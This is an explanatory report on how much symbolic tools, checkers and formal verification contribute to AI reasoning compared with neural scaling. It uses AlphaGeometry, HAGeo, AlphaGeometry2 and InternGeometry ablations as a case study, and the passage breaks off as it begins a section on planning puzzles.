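# Symbolic tools, formal verification and neural scaling: what makes AI reasoning systems reliable

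## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many of the strongest AI reasoning systems combine a neural network, which learned from examples, with a hand-written program that follows explicit rules, such as a code interpreter, a proof checker or a set of software tests. Researchers disagree about how much each part contributes. Some say the rule-following programs account for much of the systems' performance, but the growth of the networks has received the credit. Others say the network does the hard part of the reasoning and will need such programs less as it grows.

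Factoring shows the division of labour in miniature. A user asks a model for two factors of 8,051. The model proposes 79 × 101; a program multiplies, gets 7,979 and rejects the pair. This goes on until the model proposes 83 × 97 and the program accepts. Each check costs one multiplication. Finding the pair is a search: someone who divides 8,051 by the primes in order has to reach the twenty-third of them, 83, before one goes in evenly. The multiplying program has no way to come up with a pair, and the model alone gives no guarantee that its pair is right. (Current models can factor so small a number unaided. The example is here for its shape.)

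A checker can accept a right answer only if one of the guesses is right. Suppose each guess is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker never errs. Then the probability that k guesses include an accepted answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, 300 guesses include one about 95% of the time. At p = 0, no number of guesses helps. Researchers report a measured version of this quantity as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

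### Networks and the scaling law

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each one, so a lower loss means better predictions.

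Scaling means improving the network with more parameters, data and computing power. The case for it rests on a regularity. As developers spend more computing power C on training, and divide it sensibly between parameters and data, the loss L follows a power law:

L(C) = E + k · C^(−α)

E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text itself, and researchers fit the constants k and α to the results of smaller training runs. In the best-known early fit, published in 2020, OpenAI researchers left out E and found α to be about 0.05. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the remaining loss by 11 percent. Each further gain takes more computing power, but the loss keeps falling along the fitted curve.

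The scaling law formula describes text prediction. It has no term for tools, and it doesn't give the number of mathematics problems a model will solve at a given loss. Anyone who argues from the scaling law to reasoning ability also needs to show how loss relates to reasoning, and the dispute over tools is partly about that relationship.

### Checkers and what they check

A symbolic tool is a program, such as a code interpreter, an algebra system or a planner, that works on exact symbols by explicit rules. A verifier, or checker, is anything that judges whether a proposed answer is right. Many verifiers are symbolic tools. Another neural model can also check answers, but less reliably.

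A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. It may still reject right ones, and a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Soundness matters most when right guesses are rare. If p is again 0.01 and a verifier accepts every right answer but also one in twenty wrong ones, only about one in six of the answers it accepts is right.

Soundness is relative to a specification, the exact statement of what counts as a right answer. If the specification for the factoring task is "two whole numbers whose product is 8,051", a sound checker will accept 1 × 8,051, because the person who wrote the specification forgot to rule out 1.

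Formal verification applies this kind of checking to whole theorems and programs, with a computer checking every step. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people (and AI systems) write mathematical statements and proofs. The factoring task looks like this in Lean:

`theorem f : ∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 := ⟨83, 97, by norm_num⟩`

Everything between the first colon and the `:=` is the specification, which states that there exist natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The rest is the proof, which supplies the two numbers and calls a routine, `norm_num`, to do the arithmetic. That routine can be as complicated as its programmers like, because it has to output a complete proof, which a small trusted program called the kernel then checks step by step. A reader who trusts the kernel needn't trust the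 routine or the AI that wrote the proof, but still has to check that the specification states the intended claim. If `1 < a` and `1 < b` were deleted, the kernel would correctly accept 1 and 8,051. The same problem arises whenever an AI translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, which is called autoformalisation, because the kernel checks the proof of the translated statement but not the translation itself.

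"Tools Are All You Need", by Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, appeared in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu (2024). Kautz gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model, a puzzle about three houses, three owners and three pets. Its answer put the dog next to the cat, which one of the clues forbids. Kautz then told the model that it could write a logical formula and use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The model translated the puzzle correctly, and the solver returned a valid arrangement.

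In the transcript, GPT-4 had written down the same valid arrangement in its first attempt, as "Scenario 1", but then discarded it for the wrong one. The solver therefore ran a full search when checking two candidates would have been enough.

The next puzzle, about four ambassadors, relies on an unstated convention that no two of them share a tie colour or a field of expertise. The model left those constraints out of its formula, and Kautz had to explain the convention to it. On a third problem, he asked whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and the model added the conclusion to the premises. A solver can then show only that the conclusion is consistent with the premises. To show that it follows, one adds its negation to the premises and checks that the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Kautz had to explain this too. The solver worked correctly throughout, but the model's specifications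 were wrong and a person had to correct them.

### Four places for a symbolic part

"The system uses Lean" or "the model has a code interpreter" can describe quite different arrangements. A symbolic part can work in four places:

1. During the search. The model calls a tool, reads the result and continues. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a set of lecture slides, draws this as a loop in which the model reasons, calls a solver or runs some code, and goes round again until it has an answer. Whether and when to make the call is up to the model.
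2. In training. Developers reward the model when an automatic check finds its answer right, and adjust its parameters to make such answers likelier. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
3. After the search. A checker certifies a finished answer. The answer is the same as before, but people have much better reason to believe it.
4. Around the model. An ordinary program, the harness, feeds the model its context, runs its tool calls and decides what happens next, for instance whether to start again after a failure.

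What an experimenter learns by removing a symbolic tool depends on where the system uses it. Turning off a code interpreter during the search may lower the score immediately. Turning off a checker that supplied rewards in training has no effect afterward, because its contribution is already in the model's parameters. A model can therefore perform well without a tool and still have gained much of its skill from one during training. Removing a final certificate also leaves the answer unchanged, but in that case the checker contributed nothing to finding it.

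Public announcements often leave it unclear at what stage a symbolic tool was used. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure neural networks, complained about this in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026). He asked whether the model had produced its proofs in one go, with Lean only checking them afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean, in which case Lean also helped to find them.

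### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that symbolic tools deserve more credit may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a system does better with tools than without them. A stronger claim is that tools account for most of the recent gains in AI reasoning. The strongest is that scaling therefore does not drive progress, so forecasts based on it are mistaken.

Few people dispute that tools help, but it is a mistake to use evidence for that claim to support the strongest one. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) reports a result from the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao, whose task was to answer questions about objects in a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says that a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while a network that recognises the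 objects and leaves the relational reasoning to a symbolic algorithm needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92 percent with a hundredth as many. The symbolic algorithm reduced the amount of data needed, which is useful when data is scarce. The result doesn't show that more data wouldn't have worked, because the pure network also reached 99 percent.

Even the middle claim is slippery, because contributions from two parts don't simply add up. Suppose a small and a large model take the same test of 100 problems, with and without a tool (the numbers are invented):

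| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 solved | 20 solved |
| Large model | 40 solved | 80 solved |

Going from the small model alone to the large model with the tool adds 70 problems, but the tool's share of that gain depends on which change is counted first. If the tool is added first, it accounts for 10 problems, or 14 percent. If the model is enlarged first, the tool accounts for 40, or 57 percent. Both calculations are correct. The tool doubles the score at both sizes, which adds more problems for the large model, so a critic could correctly attribute part of the tool's value to the model's growth. Real systems can show the opposite pattern, in which a tool helps a weak model a lot and a strong one only a little. Only measurements at more than one model size can distinguish these patterns.

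Python interpreters and satisfiability solvers are older than language models. A tool that stayed the same from one year to another can't by itself explain why scores rose in that time, but it may be part of the explanation if developers had only just connected it to their models or trained them to use it well.

### Who holds what, and why

Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Gary Marcus make the fullest recent case for hybrids in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). Neurosymbolic systems combine networks with explicit symbols, and Belle and Marcus count Google DeepMind's geometry program AlphaGeometry among the successes. They argue mainly that reliable answers about objects in the world require a world model, roughly an internal account of what those objects are and how they behave, and they think hybrids can provide one. One weakness they see in pure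 networks is that a network outputs probabilities, so it may predict something that breaks a rule. Another is that networks do poorly on cases unlike their training data, whereas logical operations, such as substituting one symbol for another, hold for any case. They conclude that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". They also object that developers build code interpreters into their products without due acknowledgement, so people credit the network with the interpreter's work. Marcus had already made this point about OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.

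Belle and Marcus argue that hybrids are "likely necessary" for progress, but not sufficient. Their argument has two weaknesses. First, the failures they cite come from studies from 2022 to 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. Concluding from these failures that a separate solver is unavoidable also requires assuming that training cannot repair them. Second, they set aside in a footnote the question of whether a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic in the same way as a logic solver does. If Python counts, nearly every commercial assistant is already a hybrid, and the thesis that AI needs hybrids is close to true by definition. Excluding Python makes the thesis more substantive, but commercial assistants are then no longer evidence for it. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) takes the broad view and includes language models with programs, tests and interpreters.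 It also notes that tools often require exact syntax, which makes the connection between model and tool brittle.

Kautz thinks a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true intelligence, which Belle and Marcus deny. He also gives the network more credit than they do, because he thinks language models are good at recognising what kind of problem it is, translating it into logic and generalising from a single example. He would leave deduction to a tool because decades of work have produced good theorem provers, and rebuilding one inside a neural network would be "computationally perverse". That argument is compatible with almost any view of scaling.

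The text people usually quote on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know about the domain, which helps for a while, but then progress levels off and a more general method that can use far more computing power overtakes theirs. He attributes this to the falling price of computation, because researchers plan as though their computing power were fixed when they will have vastly more in a few years.

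Sutton's essay leaves more room for symbolic programs than its reputation suggests. He names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 was mostly rule-based search, with little learning. He warns against building in human knowledge of the domain. A proof checker has the rules of logic built in but no advice on how to find a proof. It lets a system make a million attempts and keep the one that works, which is a way of using computation to get results, as the essay recommends. An expert's list of geometry tricks, by contrast, would be the kind of built-in knowledge he warns against. Sutton seems to take a stricter view than this, since he told the journalist who wrote the Scientific American piece that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

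Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need, and the "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on computation have historically beaten those that rely on human knowledge. Only the hard reading directly contradicts Belle and Marcus. Sutton's essay is also an odd source of support for developers of large language models, since he doubts that these models lead to general intelligence. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh reconstructs his reason as being that the models can't learn on the job, so developers will need a new architecture however far they scale them.

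Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. In 2015 he, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for operations on large vectors to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols, as Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* recounts. Yet his picture of reasoning looks a lot like the factoring example. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that an intelligent machine needs one component to check whether a proposed output is good and another to search for the best one. But he thinks the search should run over continuous internal representations instead of words or symbols, and he calls it "very primitive" search when language models write out many candidates and pick one. He also doesn't believe that scaling up today's methods will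 be enough.

So neither of the two famous critics of symbolic AI argues that bigger language models will be enough. Others hold that view and cite Sutton for it. It was a minority view in 2025 among members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In a survey, a large majority of them said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, though their expectations can't settle the question.

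In January 2026 Logical Intelligence, a company that sells software for machine-checked proofs, named LeCun the founding chair of its technical research board. Marcus declared LeCun's reversal complete in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*. But LeCun says in the announcement that his opinion "has always been" that reasoning is an optimisation problem, in which a function gives each candidate answer a number, called its energy, and the system looks for the answer with the lowest energy. This is the same checker and search he described in his interview, still without symbols. He has joined a company that uses formal proof, but he hasn't endorsed the theory Marcus attributes to him. In April he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to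 AI* (2026).

Sutton has not changed his position. At a conference in July, he repeated the bitter lesson and urged researchers to let agents discover regularities for themselves, as Hu Hanyan (胡含嫣, 2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. The same month he founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and he now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Marcus has softened his position slightly. In October he said that OpenAI's mathematical system might be a legitimate step towards general intelligence, or might just be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers are easy to check, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which.

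### Tests of credit

His complaint suggests which experiments would help. The simplest is an ablation, which removes one part of a system and measures how far performance falls. Ablations show that the system depends on a part, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the part deserves the credit. The factoring system gives unreliable answers without the multiplier and no answers without the model, so the same evidence could be used to credit either part with the whole result.

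A better test replaces the part with something crude. If a loop that tries each prime in turn replaces the model, the system factors 8,051 after 23 divisions, so the model was doing nothing that a few lines of code couldn't do. The same loop would have far too many candidates to try on a 100-digit product of two 50-digit primes, and a model that found those factors would deserve credit. The checker can be replaced in the same way. If a majority vote among the model's own answers picks correct answers as well as a proof checker does, the checker isn't adding much to the score, though it may still add to people's confidence.

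Experimenters can also replace one part of a system with a stronger one and leave the rest unchanged. A good modern factoring algorithm can factor a 100-digit number within hours on an ordinary computer without a neural network, so on this task a better symbolic search would help more than a better guesser. On other tasks, most of the improvement comes from using a larger model with the same checker. This test bears most directly on forecasts because it shows which part was limiting the system.

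All of these comparisons can mislead if the systems use different amounts of computation. A system with a checker typically makes many attempts, while the system it is compared with often gets one. At p = 0.01, 300 attempts with a sound checker succeed 95 percent of the time, against 1 percent for a single guess. A fairer comparison gives the second system 300 attempts too and has it choose among them without the checker. How well it chooses depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the right answer turns up in 1 percent of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 5 percent, a vote will nearly always choose wrongly, so the gain comes from the checker. But a vote does nearly as well as the checker if the right answer turns up in 40 percent of attempts and the wrong ones scatter, in which case most of the gain comes from the extra attempts. A fair comparison also counts the computation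 used to run the checker and, where a checker supplied the rewards in training, the computation used for that training.

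## Olympiad geometry: AlphaGeometry with its parts removed

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program from January 2024, proves theorems in plane geometry by combining a small language model with a hand-written deduction engine. It is a good test case for judging how much each part of such a system contributes, because its developers removed its parts one at a time and other researchers have since rebuilt it with both cruder and stronger parts.

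The test problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) translated the contest's geometry problems since 2000 into a formal language, except for about a quarter that the language could not express. The rest became a set of 30 problems, and AlphaGeometry solved 25 of them. On a rough conversion of contest scores, the average gold medallist would solve 25.9.

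### The loop on a simple triangle

Take a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine deduces everything it can from AB = AC. It doesn't reach the goal, because its rules only relate points that are already in the diagram.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. Now AB = AC, BD = DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C match. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

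The model contributes only the midpoint here. In general it proposes points, and the engine makes every deduction. Harder problems need more points (three for problem 3 of the 2015 Olympiad), and the possible points are unlimited, so the program tries many. At each turn the model proposes 32 continuations, and a beam search keeps the 512 most probable sequences of points. The engine tries each sequence, and the search runs for up to 16 turns.

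Half of the engine is a list of if-then rules. If a line joins the midpoints of two sides of a triangle, for example, then it is parallel to the third side. The engine applies every rule to every set of points that fits, stores the conclusions and repeats until it finds nothing new.

The other half is algebra, because olympiad proofs often depend on long chains of equal angles or ratios that no short rule covers. The engine turns each such equality into a linear equation. If s(AB) is the angle between the line AB and the horizontal, then ∠ABC = ∠XYZ becomes s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ). Ratios of lengths become linear in the same way once the engine takes logarithms. It then runs Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving simultaneous equations by adding multiples of one to another. Trinh and colleagues give this example:

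a − b = b − c
d − c = a − d
b − c = c − e

The first equation gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d, so b = d, which is not among the three equations. The engine adds b = d to the facts the rules can use. The rules may then produce another equation, and the two halves alternate until neither adds anything. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors.

### A model taught by the engine

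The language model learned all its geometry from the engine's output. The developers' program sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the engine deduced what it could from each. For every conclusion, the program then traced which premises the proof had used. Suppose the engine proves that HA is perpendicular to BC using two points, D and E, that aren't needed to state the result. The program moves D and E from the problem into the solution, so the model has to learn to add them itself.

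After 72 hours on 100,000 processors, this had produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed an added point. The developers trained the model on all 100 million and then again on the 9 million. None of the 30 test problems was in the data. The model was small by current standards, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens.

So the engine helps both during the search and in training. Even the 91 million theorems without an added point were useful. A model trained only on the other 9 million solved 21 problems instead of 25, which suggests that a model can choose helpful points more easily after learning what the engine can do with them.

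### Removing parts, and dividing the credit

Trinh and colleagues ran reduced versions of the system on the same 30 problems:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Full engine, with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with points from human-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with a fifth of the training data | 21 |
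| AlphaGeometry with a beam of 8 instead of 512 | 21 |

The engine solves 11 more problems with the trained model than it does alone, compared with one more with GPT-4 and four more with the heuristics. The model keeps most of its advantage with a beam 64 times smaller, so the guesses it ranks highest are good.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides credit for the 25 solved problems by averaging what each part adds over the two possible orders. If the engine comes first, it gets credit for 14 problems and the model gets the other 11. If the model comes first, and we assume it solves nothing alone, it gets 0 and the engine gets all 25. The averages are 19.5 for the engine and 5.5 for the model, so by this measure the engine accounts for 78 percent of the result.

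The supposed zero matters a great deal here. It comes from a test in which GPT-4 wrote complete proofs in ordinary prose and got none of the 30 right. But GPT-4 is a different model, and the results have no entry for AlphaGeometry's own model working alone. In general, if the engine alone solves e problems, the model alone m and the pair b, the model's credit is

(m + b − e) / 2

With e = 14 and b = 25, each problem that the model could solve alone would give the model another half point of credit. At m = 14, the two would get 12.5 points each.

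Another defence of the zero is that without the engine there would have been no training data, and so no model. But that defence also exposes a flaw in the averaging, which gives a part credit for being indispensable. A more recent geometry engine, from *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026), solves 16 of the 30 problems, but none without its algebra and none without its rules. The formula gives the algebra and the rules 8 each, regardless of how hard either was to build.

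### Wu's method

The strongest earlier method that Trinh and colleagues reported was Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. It gives every point in the problem coordinates, without adding new points, then turns the hypotheses and the conclusion into polynomial equations and tests by repeated division whether the conclusion follows.

For the triangle above, let B be (0, 0), C be (1, 0) and A be (x, y). The hypothesis AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to 2x − 1 = 0. The angles at B and C have tangents y/x and y/(1 − x), which are equal when y(1 − 2x) = 0. This polynomial is −y times 2x − 1, so dividing it by 2x − 1 leaves no remainder, which proves the theorem. In principle, the method can decide any geometric statement expressible as equations. In practice, the polynomials may become too large for the computer's memory, and people can't follow the resulting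 proofs.

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, with a limit of 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, translated the problems again by hand and solved 15, even though their software could not express four of the 30. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. When they combined the method with AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, without the language model, they solved 21 with a limit of five minutes per problem. The title's comparison with silver medallists is a little generous, since silver medallists average 22.9 and bronze medallists 19.3. Still, the combination raised the best result without a neural network from 18 to 21, which cut AlphaGeometry's lead from seven problems to four. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

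### Random points

A result from December 2025 weakens the case for the language model even more. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept AlphaGeometry's loop but replaced the language model with a random choice of points. They also rewrote the engine, cutting the average time per problem from 43 seconds to 1.75. The new engine solved 15 of the 30 problems alone and 25 with random points, the same number as AlphaGeometry.

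The full system, HAGeo, chooses points a little more cleverly and solves 28. It takes measurements from a numerical drawing of the diagram to find coincidences that haven't been proved yet. For example, in a triangle ABC whose altitudes meet at H, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides. A midpoint seldom lands on an existing circle without a reason, so HAGeo treats it as a promising point to add. It does the same with reflections, feet of perpendiculars, and points where three or more lines or circles meet. Each attempt adds randomly chosen candidates over six rounds, and HAGeo makes up to 4,096 attempts per problem.

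The heuristics that solved 18 problems in AlphaGeometry's own comparison were much more rigid. They were templates such as "if M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of CD, add the midpoint of AD", applied without using the drawing. AlphaGeometry's higher score was therefore weaker evidence for the value of its neural network than it seemed in 2024.

Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. The ninth step of its proof of problem 1 from 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. They suspect a programming mistake. If so, the error is in the supposedly reliable symbolic part. AlphaGeometry had no separate checker like Lean's kernel, so it relied on the same engine to find the steps and to ensure they were correct. For HAGeo, a former IMO gold medallist checked the proofs on the 30 problems by hand.

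Thirty problems are few, and most of these are fairly easy by olympiad standards, so Duan and colleagues assembled 409 more, with difficulty ratings from users of a Chinese olympiad site. HAGeo and the random method had 2,048 attempts at each:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
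| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

AlphaGeometry only matches chance on the harder problems, although one would expect a trained model to do better than chance there because there are more ways to go wrong.

The comparison isn't quite fair to AlphaGeometry, though. To run it on one 64-core machine instead of the original pool of 10,000 processor workers, Duan and colleagues cut its beam from 512 to 16 and its depth from 16 turns to 8. In the 2024 tests, reducing the beam to 8 lowered the number of problems AlphaGeometry solved from 25 to 21. If the smaller beam lowered its score by the same share here, its score with the full beam would be about 210, slightly above random points and well below HAGeo. Each engine run also had a 60-second limit, which is tight for an engine that averages 43 seconds before any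 points are added.

Besides being faster, the new engine can reason about two differently named points that turn out to be the same point, which AlphaGeometry's engine can't. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It may be much easier to start with the point X′ where a meets the circle, prove that X′ lies on b, and conclude that X′ is X. This method only works after something has proposed X′, so it adds little to the engine's score when the engine runs alone (15, against 14 for the old one), but it may help a lot once points are being added, even at random.

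The obvious missing experiment is to run AlphaGeometry's language model with HAGeo's engine. Without it, we can't conclude from the 25 problems solved with random points that the network was useless in 2024. With the engine used then, the network raised the score from 14 to 25, and no other method of choosing points got above 18. Duan and colleagues do show that a better engine makes good guesses much less necessary.

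### AlphaGeometry2 and stronger parts

AlphaGeometry2, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGeometry, improved nearly everything at once. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, splitting some in two for a total of 50. The original AlphaGeometry solves 27 of these, AlphaGeometry2 solves 42, and the average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

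They changed four things:

- The formal language can now express moving points, linear equations between angles or lengths, and questions of the form "find the angle". It covers 44 of the 50 problems, up from 33.
- The engine is over 300 times faster and can handle two names for one point.
- The language model uses the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and trained on about 300 million theorems. It also receives a list of what the engine has already deduced.
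- Several differently configured searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

Much of AlphaGeometry2's gain depended on extending the language used to state problems. The original system could express 33 of the 50 problems and solved 27, leaving six that it could express but not solve. AlphaGeometry2 solved 15 more, so at least nine of these were problems the original could not express. People wrote the extensions that made those problems expressible. The larger language was not enough by itself, however. The new engine alone solves 16 of the 50, just two more than the old one, and the other 26 solutions all needed added points.

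Chervonyi and colleagues varied the amount of search on those 26 problems. The system solved two when the model gave only its most probable answer, and nine with 32 varied samples. One full search tree brought the total on all 50 problems to 38, about 22 of which needed added points, and the parallel searches solved the rest of the 26. The model's first guess is therefore usually wrong, and the system depends on an engine fast enough to try thousands of others.

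They also trained models of different sizes. Larger models had a lower loss, as the scaling law predicts, but a model with 3.3 billion parameters solved about as many olympiad problems as smaller ones did, and even larger models did no better. There was little room for improvement, though, since one search tree already solved 38 of the 44 problems that the language could express. More training did help, at least early on. The system solved 27 problems after only 250 training steps, matching the original AlphaGeometry's final score, and 38 after further training.

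The closest substitute for the missing experiment is a comparison on the original 30 problems. AlphaGeometry2, which uses a trained model, solves 28 of them with a single search tree and all 30 with all its searches running. HAGeo, which uses heuristics, also solves 28, and adding points at random solves 25. All three use fast engines that can handle two names for one point, but their search budgets differ. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes both AlphaGeometry2 and HAGeo as reaching gold-medal level, but HAGeo's result is on these 30 easier problems, and nobody has published its score on all 50.

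Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts see superhuman creativity in some of AlphaGeometry2's solutions. Their leading example is problem 4 of 2024, which the program solved within 30 seconds by adding one point, the foot of the perpendicular from A to the bisector of angle B. That point always lies on the line through the midpoints of AB and AC, and both midpoints appear in the problem. HAGeo's list of coincidences includes a perpendicular whose foot falls on some other line, and HAGeo solved the same problem in under 20 seconds. The construction may well surprise a human contestant, but a program can find it without a neural network.

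### The language model without the engine

Chervonyi and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the credit calculation. They had trained their model on whole proofs, so they had it write 32 whole proofs for each olympiad problem and used the engine only to check individual steps afterwards. For each step, the engine checked whether the stated conclusion followed from the stated premises by the one rule the model had cited.

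The model made few syntax errors, and most of its steps counted as valid, though that count included some the check could not confirm. It produced no complete proofs. These findings are compatible because a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. If each step in a 50-step proof independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, the whole proof has about an 8 percent chance of being right. Larger models did no better than small ones here either.

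So m = 0 is a measured result for AlphaGeometry2. With e = 16 and b = 42, the formula credits the engine with 29 problems and the model with 13, or 31 percent, up from 22 percent for the original AlphaGeometry. Chervonyi and colleagues say the model's mostly valid steps support the idea that language models could eventually manage without symbolic tools, but they expect the tools to stay essential until models are faster and stop hallucinating.

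### A better network with the same engine

The best evidence for the network comes from a system that uses a general language model. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, connected a 32-billion-parameter model to a deduction engine. Their system, InternGeometry, generates reasoning in ordinary language, then adds a point or proposes an intermediate claim for the engine to prove. The engine returns the result, and the process repeats for up to 200 steps. InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, with 256 attempts at each.

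After initial training on worked examples, the model solved 22 problems. Reinforcement learning on gradually harder problems then doubled that to 44. The engine was unchanged, so all of the gain is in the network, but the engine helped produce it by determining which attempts earned a reward.

Removing other parts also lowered the score. It fell to 35 when the model could only add points and not propose claims, and to 23 when the model also lacked its written reasoning. The largest drop, to 20, came from removing the routine that condenses the history of earlier steps, a simple part of the surrounding program.

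Zhao and colleagues stress that they used 13,000 training examples, 0.004 percent of AlphaGeometry2's total. That figure excludes everything the general model had learned beforehand, so it is a poor measure of how much data the task requires. A general model also needs special training to do well. Li and colleagues connected GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to the original AlphaGeometry engine, and each solved 17 of the 30 problems, only two more than GPT-4 had in 2024. They also trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 problems from their own engine. Combined with that engine, it solved 22.

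### An engine for one field

There is a strong case that the symbolic part deserves most of the credit in olympiad geometry, but plane geometry suits symbolic methods unusually well. Wu's method can in principle settle any theorem that can be stated in equations, and an engine can work out in seconds everything that follows from a diagram. Few other branches of mathematics offer either advantage. Trinh and colleagues suggest extending their approach to other fields, but they note that each field would need its own engine, which takes deep expertise in that field to build.

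The engine also contains a great deal of human work. Its rules go back to a system that Chinese researchers published in 2000, and its algebra extends another group's program. Sutton warns against building in this kind of domain knowledge. But the engine can also turn computing power into training data without limit, so AlphaGeometry serves about equally well as an example of his essay's argument and as a counterexample to it.

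The unsolved problems show this narrowness most clearly. Six of AlphaGeometry2's eight failures are problems that its language can't express, such as those with inequalities or a variable number of points. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote several pages of rules for inequalities but left them out of the system. The other two failures need techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks. InternGeometry solved both with an engine to which Zhao and colleagues had added theorems, but most of its own failures are also problems that its engine can't express. A larger network can't remove these limits while the engine has to carry out every deduction.

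Translating problems into the formal language is another obstacle. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems expressible in AlphaGeometry2's language. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate a large collection of contest problems, and fewer than a fifth were translated and passed a numerical check without manual repair.

At the 2025 olympiad, AlphaGeometry2 took the geometry problem in ordinary language and solved it in 20 seconds. It could not solve the other five problems, which were outside geometry. DeepMind had used a separate system, AlphaProof, for such problems in 2024. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), general language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in 2025, writing their proofs in prose.

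## Planning puzzles with an outside checker

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and solving it means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, a formal language that states what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A program can then check a proposed plan step by step, accepting it only if every action is permitted and the last one reaches the goal. AlphaGeometry's engine made all the deductions itself, whereas a plan checker only tests the plans it is given. Planning tests therefore show how much a language model gains from being told only whether its plan works.

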